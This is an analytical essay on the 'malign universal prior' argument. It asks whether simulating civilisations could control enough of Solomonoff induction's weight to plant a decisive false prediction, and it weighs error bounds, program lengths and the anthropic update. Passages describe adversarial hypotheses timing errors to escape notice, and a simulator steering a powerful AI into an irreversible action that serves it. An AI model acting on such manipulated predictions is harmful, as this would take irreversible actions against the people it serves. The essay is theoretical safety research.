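Not every civilisation has to carry out this plan. The random bits on the machine's input tape can act as chance events within Adversaria, so the inhabitants may act differently on different inputs. Christiano observed that a civilisation which attempts the plan with probability 1/1,000 loses only about ten bits compared with one that always does. He considered this a small loss, although it would be enough to decide a close contest with the honest hypothesis.

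In Wyeth's version, Adversaria runs many simulations of Predictoria and intervenes in them just after important decisions. People in Predictoria who rely on M must then take seriously the possibility that they are in such a simulation and that whoever runs it will punish some of their choices. The expected punishment can change their decision even if every prediction until then was correct.

### Why running time costs nothing

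Adversaria's program may have to run through billions of years of evolution, and then through simulations of other universes, before it prints anything useful. The long running time doesn't reduce the program's weight, which depends only on its length. A program that repeats a loop 10^(10^10) times can be shorter than one that repeats the same loop a particular 30-digit number of times, because a 30-digit number without a pattern takes about 100 bits to write down.

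Xu lists several programs that could predict what a certain person will type. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. The last does by far the most computation, but it may be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, because the early universe was probably much simpler to describe than the Earth is now. Xu also lists a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. This takes even more computation, but M doesn't penalise programs for the amount of computation they do.

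A prior could penalize running time, though switching to such a prior would not defend M itself. The speed prior, in Xu's description, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs for 2^300 steps incurs a penalty of 300 bits. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an intuitive reason for such a penalty, that predicting people well shouldn't require thinking about aliens. But the honest hypothesis also computes an entire universe, so it would be heavily penalized too. A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that a strict time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The remaining programs would be shortcuts and approximations, and Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that even very fast programs could be malign.

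### How a shortest program can take a detour

The shortest description of one universe could go through another. Xu invented a programming language called python^10 to show how. In python^10, every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The language reduces each run of ten to a single character, deletes any letters and digits that are not in such a run, and passes the result to the ordinary Python interpreter. The direct way to display "Hello, world!" is to write each letter of the command "print" ten times, which takes 67 characters including the brackets and the quoted text.

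Python also has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. Since python^10 leaves quoted text alone, a programmer can write each letter of "exec" ten times and then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. This version takes 66 characters, one fewer than the direct version, and the difference grows with the length of the program. If a program has 1,000 letters and digits outside quotation marks, the direct version needs 10,000 characters for them, while the exec version needs about 1,044.

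Suppose that python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks. Nearly all shortest programs would run without it, because they would use "exec". Xu suggests that Adversaria could play the same role as "exec". The shortest way to produce the camera's data might be to compute Adversaria and have its inhabitants output the data. Nothing would then prevent the inhabitants from changing the data later.

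The example proves that an indirect program can be the shortest, but python^10 was designed to make direct programs long. The indirect program adds a fixed 44 characters and saves nine for every letter or digit that follows. For Adversaria to offer a similar saving, its inhabitants must have an efficient way of singling out this camera among all the data they could reproduce. Xu thinks they might, because they only care about data on which someone will base an important decision using M. This must shorten the program by more than the length needed to describe Adversaria and its output rule, and only a comparison of program lengths can establish whether it does.

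### Whether a program must be longer to turn malign

One objection would make the comparison unnecessary. A program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then prints false ones must apparently contain everything a correct predictor contains, plus an instruction to change behaviour after N bits. If so, it would always be longer than the correct predictor and have less weight.

This is right about programs made by modifying an honest one. If the instruction "after bit N, reverse every bit" adds 40 bits, the honest program outweighs the modified one by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. Xu replies that adversarial hypotheses do not have this structure. Adversaria's program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and an output rule. Its inhabitants copy the data because they want influence, and they stop copying for the same reason. Both behaviors follow from the same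 laws, so the program has no separate instruction for the change that could be deleted to make it shorter and harmless. Making the inhabitants go on copying forever would usually require extra instructions.

The reply shows that the objection fails as a general proof, but it doesn't show that any adversarial hypothesis is shorter than the honest one. The two hypotheses are unrelated programs, and either could be shorter.

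The timing of the change does affect the total weight of the adversarial hypotheses. Different civilisations, or the same civilisation with different chance events, would intervene at different moments. Each moment that passes without an intervention eliminates the programs that predicted one there. Wyeth adds that the pivotal moments have short descriptions, and only so many moments can have one. Fewer than 2^20 moments, about a million, can be described in under 20 bits. Pivotal moments therefore become rarer, and people in Predictoria should eventually learn that they are not in a simulation in which someone intervenes. But the complexity of moments grows so slowly with time that the fear of an intervention could influence them for many years.

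Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes, suggested that simulators could prevent this decline, but his method can only delay it. After each intervention, they could reuse their computing power to start a new simulation from an untouched copy of Predictoria, so that some simulations would always have an intervention still to come. But each program can first depart from the true data only once, and the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of programs that will depart but have not yet done so must shrink towards zero as the data get longer.

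### The argument as numbered premises

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rewrote Christiano's argument as eight numbered steps in order to rebut it. They named it the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing all his experiences. Their version concerns a program that learns to imitate a person. For M, the argument needs these premises:

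1. Someone in Predictoria conditions M on a sensor's data and will make an important decision based on its predictions.
2. Some short program computes a universe, Adversaria, in which intelligent life evolves and comes to control large resources.
3. Some of Adversaria's inhabitants work out that programs which compute their universe contribute to M, and which places in it the short output rules read.
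4. They want to influence other universes enough to pay the cost of trying.
5. They can find out, or guess with a reasonable chance of success, what data the sensor has recorded and which prediction the decision depends on.
6. They reproduce the data in the places that the output rules read, and replace the true continuation with a false one at that prediction.
7. The programs that compute such universes and read those places have a combined weight in M at least comparable to that of the honest hypotheses.
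8. The false continuations mostly favour the same prediction and do not cancel out.

Therefore, M gives a false prediction a substantial probability at the moment when an important decision depends on it.

Premises 2 to 6 establish only that adversarial hypotheses exist, which is easy to show without those premises. For example, M includes a program with the camera's data written into it, followed by any false continuation we like, but such a program is usually too long to have much weight. The argument uses agents because they could supply the data without it having to be written into the program.

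Premise 7 moves from the existence of adversarial programs to their influence on M's predictions. If the adversarial programs together have as much weight as the honest ones and agree on a false next bit, M gives that bit a probability of one half (ignoring all other programs). If their combined weight is smaller by a factor of 2^5, the probability is 1/33, or about 3 per cent. At a factor of 2^40, it is less than one in a trillion, and hardly any decision would be affected. A reviewer of Xu's essay complained that verbal arguments about such universes make it hard to keep count, and wanted numerical estimates of how many universes with scheming inhabitants, and how many people who use M to make decisions, have programs below a given length.

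Cohen and Hutter accept that the adversarial hypothesis is coherent but deny that it would have much weight. They think the inhabitants need luck to reproduce this particular sensor's data, and that this luck adds as many bits to the adversarial hypothesis as the pointer adds to the honest one. They therefore object to premise 7, and their objection depends on the requirement in premise 5 that the inhabitants find the right data.

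Premise 4, about motives, is easier to defend than it may look because, as Xu emphasises, the argument needs only one suitable universe. Most civilisations can be indifferent to M or too complex to matter, as long as one is neither. But motives can also depend on what everyone else does. Xu considers a case where people in every universe recognise the danger and refuse to use M, so nobody has a reason to manipulate it. This breaks down if people in some universes fail to notice the danger or cannot coordinate. Xu also considers a feedback effect, in which adversaries who take over one universe use it to gain influence over others. He was unsure whether this would matter much, since controlling another universe adds little to their weight if its program is longer.

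### What the two universes must be like

Wyeth lists the conditions each universe must meet for the argument to work. The reasons in the table below are partly his, and the last column gives the kind of test that could settle whether a condition holds.

| Universe | Demand | Why the argument needs it | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaria | It has a short program. | Each extra bit halves its weight. | Comparison of program lengths on a fixed reference machine |
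| Adversaria | Intelligent life evolves there. | If the program had to describe intelligence itself, it would be simpler to use that description to find the predictor in Predictoria. | Theory and simulations of how often simple laws lead to evolution |
| Adversaria | Life evolves fairly quickly. | A pointer to a very late time may be too long. | Bound on the complexity of the times at which the inhabitants could act |
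| Adversaria | Its inhabitants care strongly about influencing universes with which they have no causal contact. | Otherwise they would not make the attempt. | Philosophical argument about values and rational choice |
| Adversaria | It has a great deal of accessible computing power. | The inhabitants have to simulate other universes. | Estimate of the cost of sufficiently accurate simulations |
| Adversaria | Its inhabitants may have to coordinate with those of similar universes. | Rival influences could cancel out. | Game theory for agents who cannot compute M |
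| Predictoria | It is computable and preferably simple. | No simulation can reproduce an uncomputable universe, and a complex one is harder to include. | Physical evidence, and comparison of program lengths |
| Predictoria | Its inhabitants can reason about Adversaria. | They can respond to its wishes only if they have some idea of them. | Analysis of whatever approximation to M they use |

Some of these demands are hard to meet together. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing the problem of late times. A program could avoid a long wait by starting Adversaria with intelligent life already in place, but it would then have to describe that life and would lose the advantage of letting it evolve. Xu's answer to a related objection may help. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so the inhabitants could prepare for a late moment that is easy to specify, though they would still have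 to keep control of the right places until then.

Only some versions of the argument require people in Predictoria to be able to reason about Adversaria. Anyone who had the exact values of M would get predictions influenced by Adversaria, even if they had never thought about it. But people in a computable universe have to approximate M, perhaps by reasoning about which simple universes exist and what their inhabitants want. An approximation that ignored simple universes might escape their inhabitants' influence.

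Even if every demand is met, Wyeth does not think Adversaria would start with a large advantage over the alternatives, and he expects its weight to decline over time.

### Who has found the argument convincing

The debate has taken place mostly in online essays and their comments. An index page, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten essays from 2018 to 2025 that develop, question or reinterpret Christiano's argument. Cohen and Hutter note that, as far as they know, none of the arguments they rebut, including Christiano's, has been peer reviewed.

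Xu finds the argument convincing as a claim about M, but suggests that it may not matter in the real world because M is so hard to compute. In a review of his essay, Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks he understates the problem. She expects it to affect any sufficiently powerful Cartesian reasoner that favours simple explanations, whether or not it uses M. Charlie Steiner accepts in the title of a 2022 essay that the prior is malign, but says "It's not a big deal."

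Others doubt that the adversaries could do what the argument requires. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asked how the adversaries could search for people who use M when they cannot compute M themselves. One reply was that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so agents might understand an inefficient procedure well enough to influence it without running it. John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's essay, argued that enough data would remove the adversaries' influence except where M's own predictions affect the world. Christiano answered that the adversaries could wait for decisions on which nobody gets feedback, but agreed that the malignity of M is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

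Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if M gave substantial weight to the possibility of a simulation, then so should we, and there would be no attack to worry about. He also thought that the Adversaria hypothesis had to include a pointer to Predictoria's planet, just as the honest hypothesis does. In April 2025, after conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat, he wrote that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", partly because M does not represent the predictor as part of the world. He still guessed that M is not malign in practice. The first commenter on his essay was more sceptical and predicted that any attempt to formalise the scenario would fail, either on an obstacle Wyeth had listed or on another one.

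## Deciding what would count as failure

The commenter who expected every formal version of the scenario to fail had none to examine. In *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (January 2025), written before he changed his mind, Wyeth complained that people make claims about the prior without proving theorems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) attempts such proofs for related complaints about AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that chooses actions by their expected reward under a version of M. To do the same for Adversaria, someone would first have to choose a statement to prove, and critics of M have had at least four in mind.

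### Four candidates

| Name | What goes wrong | Does the error bound exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial majority | At some step, adversarial hypotheses hold more than half of the weight that remains in M. | No |
| Many errors | M keeps giving false bits a high probability, without end. | Yes, if the source is computable |
| Decisive error | At the step on which an important decision depends, M gives the false bit a probability above a stated threshold. | Not in general |
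| Costly action | Someone who acts on M loses far more than someone who acts on the honest hypothesis. | Only if each decision has limited stakes and does not affect the data |

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed the adversarial majority as a definition. Under this definition, an agent in a simpler world is malign if, given the observations, it is more probable that the agent is simulating them than that they come from the real world. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses a looser definition, in which another universe controls "some non-trivial fraction of our prediction".

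Holding a majority of the weight does no harm by itself. If Adversaria's program outweighed the honest one a million to one but its inhabitants never altered a bit, every prediction would still be correct. The share of weight also depends on how one divides M among hypotheses, as Lang's example showed. The time at which a hypothesis departs from the truth matters too. A program that copies the honest data until step 3^^^3 and then reverses every bit is certain to go wrong, but only at a step nobody will ever reach.

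The conclusion of the numbered argument was that M makes a decisive error, meaning that it gives a false prediction substantial probability when an important decision depends on it. To prove this, we need to compare the weight that departs from the truth at that step with the weight that does not.

### An example with a 20-bit lead

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the honest hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1000), and the adversarial hypotheses together have a weight of 2^(−980). Only these programs have matched all the camera's data so far. At the decisive step, the honest program outputs a 1 and all the adversarial programs output a 0.

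The odds are 2^20, or about a million to one, in favour of the adversaries. M therefore gives the 0 a probability of about 99.9999 per cent, and anyone who relies on it will act as if the 0 were certain. The camera then records a 1, which M gave a probability of about one in a million, so its log loss on this bit is 20 bits. The 1 rules out all the adversarial programs, and the honest hypothesis has all the remaining weight.

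The same calculation gives a general limit. Let h be the weight of the honest hypothesis, and let A be the total weight of the adversarial hypotheses that have matched the data up to step T. M gives these data a probability of A + h. However much more data arrives, the honest program will have printed all of it correctly, so M never gives the full record a probability below h. The loss after step T is the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so

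total log loss after step T ≤ log₂((A + h)/h).

If other programs have also survived, we add their weight to A. If the honest hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite bits, we multiply each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the data so far. The formula then limits how much M's loss can exceed that of the honest hypothesis.

In the example, the adversaries can make M lose at most 20 bits. They could cause the whole loss with one confident false prediction. Or they could divide into groups that depart at different times, with half of the remaining weight departing each time. M would then give the false bit a probability of one half on about twenty occasions and lose one bit on each.

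| Probability that M gives the false bit each time | Loss each time, in bits | How often this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 20 | once |
| 97% | 5 | 4 times |
| 50% | 1 | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.15 | 131 times |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 1,379 times |

The ordinary error bound allows M a total loss of 1,000 bits here, because the honest program is 1,000 bits long. By the time of the alteration, M has already lost about 980 bits, since it gives the data so far a probability of about 2^(−980). The false prediction adds the last 20. If we deleted all the adversarial programs from M, it would lose the full 1,000 bits before the alteration and nothing afterwards. Adversaria's inhabitants therefore move 20 bits of loss from the period when M was learning about the camera to a moment they choose, without changing the total. A critic who measures only total loss will not notice any harm.

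If the source is computable, M cannot keep making confident false predictions forever, whatever the inhabitants of other universes do. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the probability that M gives to anything other than the true next symbol is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. This still allows a decisive error, because one bad step in a million is a tiny fraction.

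### Restarting from untouched copies

Wei Dai's proposal that simulators keep restarting from untouched copies of Predictoria seems to get around the limit. In the passage Wyeth quotes, Dai imagines a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. He concludes that the simulations' combined weight does not fall relative to that of the real Predictoria, and that people there should keep expecting departures from their normal physics.

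The adversaries cannot keep their million-to-one lead forever while intervening in 1 per cent of the simulations in each round. If they did, M would give a false continuation a probability of about 1 per cent every round and lose 0.0145 bits each time, which would use up the 20-bit budget after 1,379 rounds. With a 500-bit lead, the budget would run out after about 34,500 rounds. These limits apply whether or not the adversaries all push events in the same direction, because the budget covers all departures together.

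Every program in M has its weight from the beginning, so a restarted copy does not inherit the weight of the copy it replaces. A new simulation is a new place in Adversaria to read data from, and the program that reads it needs its own pointer. Picking out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, and picking out one of a trillion trillion takes about 80. All programs that begin with Adversaria's laws share a fixed total weight, so an endless series of simulations has to divide that weight.

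But the weight can decline very slowly. Suppose the simulations that intervene in round k hold a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the adversarial weight (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1). As long as the adversaries far outweigh the honest hypothesis, the probability that M assigns to an intervention in round k is about 1/(k + 1), which is 10 per cent in round 9 and 1 per cent in round 99.

After 1,000 quiet rounds, the remaining adversarial hypotheses still outweigh the honest one by about 1,000 to 1, and the honest hypothesis does not catch up until about round one million. Under M, however, the probability of an intervention in round 1,001 is only about 0.1 per cent. An adversarial majority can therefore last a very long time while almost every prediction is good. Dai is nearly right about the majority if he means a limited period, but wrong to infer that people in Predictoria should constantly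 expect departures.

### Moments with short descriptions

The probabilities in this series are exactly those of Laplace's rule for an event that has not yet happened. In his January essay, Wyeth expected departures from normal physics to look less and less likely, roughly as Laplace's rule predicts, but "with a preference for departures at simple times".

This preference underlies the counting argument in his later essay, that pivotal moments become rare because few moments have short descriptions. A complete hypothesis about a simulated Predictoria must specify when the intervention happens. We can combine these hypotheses into one probabilistic hypothesis with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention, giving more weight to moments with shorter descriptions. Step 2^40 might take about 15 bits to describe, while a typical 13-digit step number takes 40 or more. An intervention at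 step 2^40 then gets tens of millions of times as much weight as one at a typical step nearby.

In their paper on black ravens, Leike and Hutter prove that for data from a computable sequence, the programs that match everything before step t and then print a wrong symbol have a combined weight in M of 2^(−K(t)), up to a constant factor. This supports Wyeth's claim that M assigns most of its probability of a departure to simple times.

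But the constant factor in the upper bound is enormous, because it includes 2 to the power of the true program's length. In the invented example that is 2^1000, so the theorem excludes the attack only at steps whose number has a complexity above roughly 1,980 bits. Such a number has nearly 2,000 binary digits or more. If a camera had recorded a billion bits a second since the Big Bang, its current step number would have only 89 binary digits.

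The proof needs this factor because the program for the data can help locate the moment. "The first time someone makes an important decision using M" is a short description, even if the number of the step it picks out has no pattern. Adversaria's inhabitants can find the step by looking at their simulation. Wyeth's counting argument still applies to such descriptions, because only a limited number are short, but it does not show when the last important moment will come.

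Leike and Hutter show that the probability M assigns to a true general hypothesis tends to 1, but that the remaining probability shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so M always assigns some weight to the hypothesis failing in the remote future. Most of that weight has no effect on present decisions.

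### The dispute over the error bounds

In 2025, two commenters on Wyeth's essay argued over whether the error bounds make the prior safe. One preferred a simplified version of Solomonoff induction that anyone could compute in principle. It gives equal weight to all programs of length N and runs each for at most T steps. This version has its own error bound. Measured in bits, its error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within these limits by at most the length of that predictor's shortest program.

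The critic asked how one could know that the hypotheses in such a mixture had no goals of their own and would generalise well. The other commenter answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds." The critic replied that these bounds were "asymptotic or average-case" and so could not rule out a hypothesis with goals that waited arbitrarily long before making a useful false prediction. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bounds would rule this out.

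The defender correctly pointed out that the bound covers the total expected error over all data points. The bound also holds after every finite number of steps, not just in the limit. But the critic answered that hypotheses with goals can also have very low total error and can choose when to be wrong. The 20-bit example supports the critic, because a single disastrous prediction uses only 20 of the 1,000 bits that the bound allows.

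Adversarial hypotheses cannot cause a decisive error through timing alone. They also need roughly as much weight as the honest hypothesis, or more, and the error bound does not determine whether they have it. If they have a million times less weight, they can add only about a millionth of a bit of error in total, whenever it occurs.

The critic also suggested that such hypotheses could time their errors to survive for a long time. A single error eliminates a deterministic program, but a probabilistic hypothesis can survive by hedging. If it gives the false bit a probability of 90 per cent, it keeps a tenth of its weight when the true bit arrives, a loss of about 3.3 bits. With a 20-bit lead, it could do this six times before the correct hypothesis caught up.

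### When someone acts on the predictions

The bounds on log loss do not measure how much a wrong prediction matters. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* considers the defence that Solomonoff induction needs only "a kilobyte worth of predictive mistakes" to match any thousand-bit predictor, and replies that mispredictions can be rare but important. In the paper's version of the attack, the simulation diverges from reality at a point chosen so that a powerful AI does something irreversible that benefits the simulator.

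One precaution is to act only when all plausible hypotheses agree. Kosoy and Appel note that this requires a very low threshold for what counts as plausible. In the invented example, the honest hypothesis has a share of only one in a million just before the decision, so a cautious reasoner who ignored every hypothesis below one in a thousand would ignore it.

Hutter's bound on decisions shows that a guarantee about actions would require a limit on the loss from any single decision. The bound assumes a limit of 1 unit. With a 20-bit budget, and if acting on the true hypothesis would lose nothing, someone who relies on M can lose at most about 28 units in total from that point on. But if one exceptional decision could lose a million units, the bound has to be rescaled and the maximum total loss rises to about 28 million, so the bound permits losing the full million on that decision.

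A small adversarial share can also be dangerous when the stakes are high. A commenter on Wyeth's essay imagined an agent whose world model suddenly predicts a utility of −10^10 for most of its available actions. If the adversarial hypotheses behind this prediction had a share of one in a million, they would lower the expected utility of each of those actions by 10,000. This could change the agent's choice even though M made almost no error. So whether an agent that acts on M suffers a large loss depends on the range of its utilities as well as on M.

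Hutter's bound also assumes that decisions do not affect the data. An agent, however, observes only the consequences of the action it takes. If M wrongly predicts that an action would be disastrous, the agent avoids it and never observes anything that would correct the mistake. The critic in the dispute over error bounds mentioned that false predictions could concern choices the agent is unlikely to make. According to another comment, the agent learns something if simulators promise a reward that does not arrive, but it may never test a threat that it obeys.

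Errors of this kind don't count against the budget, which covers only predictions that the data later settle. They can also arise without adversaries. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes reference machines that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and an agent whose prior is based on one may never recover. In a note he added to his January essay, Wyeth calls the malign prior argument plausible, but thinks it is an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

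### A proved failure that its discoverers did not count against M

A proof that M violates some condition does not settle whether M is at fault. The philosopher Jean Nicod held that observing an F that is a G should increase our belief that all Fs are Gs. For example, observing a black raven should increase our belief that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter proved that M sometimes violates this criterion, whichever reference machine one chooses.

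A simple example of theirs shows how this can happen. Almost all of the prior's weight is on three hypotheses. Half is on seeing only non-black things that are not ravens, a quarter is on seeing only black ravens, and a quarter is on seeing one black raven and then only non-black ravens. Belief that all ravens are black starts at about 75 per cent, because the first two hypotheses imply it. If the first observation is a black raven, the first hypothesis is ruled out and belief falls to about 50 per cent. The small remaining weight is on M itself, which ensures that the whole mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

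The effect persists on every computable sequence that contains no non-black raven. Some programs print the data correctly up to a point and then run forever without printing more. They count in favour of "all ravens are black" because they never print a non-black raven. The next observation rules out these programs, and the hypothesis loses their support. At infinitely many steps, this loss outweighs the support the observation adds.

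Rescaling limits these falls to finitely many steps, but it does not remove another violation that Leike and Hutter prove. Suppose a computable sequence contains no non-black ravens and infinitely many observations other than black ravens. At some step, seeing a black raven instead of the actual observation would have lowered belief that all ravens are black. By then, most of M's weight is on programs that predict the actual observation, and a black raven would eliminate them. A substantial share of the programs that remain go on to print a non-black raven.

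Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion and support this with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random from one of these worlds, without knowing which, and it is a black raven. Drawing a black raven is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so the observation is evidence that not all ravens are black. A good reasoner should violate Nicod's criterion here, whether or not it uses M.

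Likewise, a proof that M gives most of its weight to adversarial hypotheses would show a fault in M only if a good reasoner with the same evidence should give them less weight.

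## Comparing the lengths of the honest and the adversarial hypothesis

To prove that adversarial hypotheses hold most of the weight, a critic would have to compare the lengths of the honest and adversarial programs. Christiano, Xu, Wyeth and others have sketched this comparison, and some have guessed at numbers, but nobody has completed it.

### The two sums

A program can describe something in stages, each using what the earlier stages supply, and the lengths of the stages add up (apart from small corrections). For the honest hypothesis,

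honest length = laws of Predictoria + starting conditions, given the laws + pointer to the sensor, given both.

The pointer must specify where the camera is, when the recording starts and which physical quantity counts as a 1. If chance events affect the data, as quantum events might, the program must also specify their outcomes or assign them probabilities, which lowers its weight. In a 2020 essay listed in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, the blogger interstice guessed that the laws take a few hundred bits and that everything else brings the total to more than 10,000. By that guess, the pointer accounts for most of the honest hypothesis's length.

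For the adversarial hypothesis,

adversarial length = laws of Adversaria + starting conditions, given the laws + output rule + cost of the inhabitants' choices.

The output rule is the pointer to the inhabitants' message. The last entry is easy to overlook because the program doesn't contain the inhabitants' decisions. Suppose chance events lead them to make the attempt in one run of Adversaria out of 1,000, and they then pick this camera's data with a probability of one in a billion. Only one run in a trillion reproduces the data, which lowers the weight about as much as adding 40 bits to the program would.

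One strategy for dealing with rivals also adds to this entry. If agents in 100 equally weighted universes want different predictions, their efforts might cancel out. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that each universe's agents could try to influence the prediction with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each universe gets about a hundredth of the influence. This adds between six and seven bits to each universe's sum.

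Since M adds up the weights of all programs that make the same prediction, a critic should compare total weights, not just the shortest honest program and the shortest adversarial one. If a million civilisations with 1,000-bit programs all try to make M predict the same false bit, their programs together weigh as much as one program of about 980 bits.

### When both universes have the same laws

Wei Dai simplified the comparison in a comment that *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes. He assumed that Predictoria and Adversaria are deterministic and have the same laws, P, but may start differently. His two sums are

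real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the planet);

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

K(P) appears in both sums and cancels. If the two starting conditions are about equally complex, only the pointers can make the sums differ much, and Dai thought these would be similar in length too. The program doesn't have to describe Adversaria's simulation technology, because the technology develops when the program runs the laws forward from Adversaria's starting condition.

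Dai also assumed that Adversaria-like civilisations have a total weight not much below that of Predictoria-like ones. This requires a civilisation at Predictoria's stage to be fairly likely to go on to run such simulations. If only one in 1,000 does, the adversarial sum rises by ten bits.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay asked whether Adversaria could exist in Predictoria's own future and reuse the records of what people had fed into the induction. Both hypotheses would then share starting conditions, so those cancel as well, and the comparison is between the length of a pointer to the original camera and the length of a pointer to a later copy of its data.

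Dai's calculations leave implicit the bits needed to specify which simulated civilisation to read. He supposed that Adversaria simulates Predictoria, but its inhabitants could have simulated any other civilisation. If they run equal numbers of simulations of a billion civilisations, a pointer to a simulation of Predictoria needs 30 bits to specify the civilisation.

### A trillion simulations

Dai thought that the sheer number of simulations would more than make up for any such penalty. Suppose that Adversaria runs 2^40 simulations of Predictoria, about a trillion, and that a program must give a simulation's number to read from it. The number takes 40 bits, so each simulation has 2^(−40) of the weight that a single simulation would have if it needed no number. The total is

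2^40 × 2^(−40) = 1,

which is the same as for the single simulation. Wyeth made this point in a reply to another commenter, saying that running a trillion simulations certainly does not multiply the prior weight by a trillion.

More simulations do help if they fill more of the places that output rules might read. Suppose nearly all places in Adversaria have addresses of about 60 bits. One simulation at a typical address has a relative weight of 2^(−60), and a trillion have a combined weight of 2^(−20). But if one special place, such as a cell that was alive at the start, has an address of only ten bits, a single simulation that controls it has a weight of 2^(−10), about a thousand times the combined weight of the trillion others.

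The inhabitants therefore gain more by controlling a place with a short address than by building many copies elsewhere. Xu similarly concludes that, because weight falls exponentially with length, very small regions of Adversaria might give its inhabitants most of the influence they could have.

### The anthropic update

If the adversaries have to specify the camera as fully as the honest hypothesis does, and also describe their own universe, they will lose. Christiano answers with what he calls the anthropic update. The adversaries only want to influence important decisions that somebody bases on M, so they imitate only the data behind such decisions and can ignore every other place in every universe that data might come from.

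*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this as an update on the fact that someone has fed the string to a Solomonoff inductor with a specific prior. Solomonoff induction can't make this update by itself. Wyeth explains that, under M, the observations might come from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust. The honest program has to use bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain.

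The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^86 cubic centimetres, so picking out one cubic centimetre by its coordinates takes about 288 bits. Picking out the start of the recording to within a hundredth of a second, in a universe 13.8 billion years old, takes another 65. If people used data from a million sensors with M to make important decisions, choosing among those sensors would take only 20 bits, a saving of more than 330. The number of sensors is invented, and an honest program might find a shorter pointer than a list of coordinates. But this rough calculation shows why Christiano thought that locating the data by way of another universe might save bits.

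To put the update into the sums, consider all the honest programs, each of which computes some universe and reads data from some place in it. Let 2^(−s) be the total weight of those whose data someone uses, with this prior, for an important decision. Suppose that the adversaries divide their efforts among these data in proportion to their honest weights. If the honest program for the camera has length H, they then pick the camera's data with probability

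2^(−H) / 2^(−s) = 2^(−(H − s)).

Choosing the data therefore adds H − s bits to the adversarial sum. Let A be the rest of that sum: Adversaria's laws, its start, the output rule and the inhabitants' willingness to try. The difference between the two hypotheses is

adversarial length − honest length = A + (H − s) − H = A − s.

H cancels out because the adversaries also have to specify Predictoria's laws and the camera's location, so the complexity of these things makes no difference by itself. Cohen, who later worked with Hutter on the rebuttal of the Cartesian Demon Argument, pointed this out in an online exchange with Christiano. The adversaries outweigh the honest hypothesis only if s, the number of bits saved by ignoring unimportant data, is larger than A, the number of bits needed to get suitable agents.

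In another discussion, Christiano gave the example that if one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the adversaries save about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion.

The adversaries can favour the most important decisions when they divide their efforts. If they give this camera's data 1,000 times the proportional share, the sum for that data falls by ten bits. They can't do this for all their targets at once because the shares must add up to 1.

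### Xu's figures in bits

Few writers have put numbers on these entries. Xu's essay gives several, which the table converts to bits.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Universes whose version of the prior favours the adversaries | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 saved |
| Decisions that are important | 1 in 1,000 | 10 saved |
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes in the shortest version | 48 |
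| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 |
| Output rule | 2 bytes at most | 16 |
| Any suitable universe with agents | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| Information that someone is using this prior for an important decision | at least a megabyte | about 8 million |

The two savings at the top total 30 to 40 bits. The Game of Life example needs 48 + 64 + 16 = 128 bits, so these savings alone would leave the adversaries about 90 to 100 bits behind. Xu nevertheless concludes from the two savings that adversaries quite probably control a non-trivial part of the prior. That conclusion requires a much larger saving, which he intends his last figure to provide.

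He reasons that many programs compute no universe at all, many universes contain no observers, some observers never think of the Solomonoff prior, and very few of their decisions are both important and based on this version of it. He thinks this adds up to at least a megabyte of "raw information", but he doesn't calculate the figure and admits to "some cart-horse issues".

The observations may contain far more than s bits of raw data, since a megabyte-long record of people discussing M may follow from a short program for a universe and a pointer. The honest program for any one important use of M contributes 2^(−H) to the total weight 2^(−s), so s can't be larger than H. If the honest hypothesis for some important decision takes 10,000 bits, the saving is at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A saving of a megabyte would require every honest program for such a decision to be at least a megabyte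 long.

Xu also says that once the adversaries have used 10 to 1,000 bytes on their universe, they have about a million left to specify a universe that suits their purposes. But they need much of that to choose the data. Every hypothesis about the camera must account for everything in its record, including details unrelated to importance.

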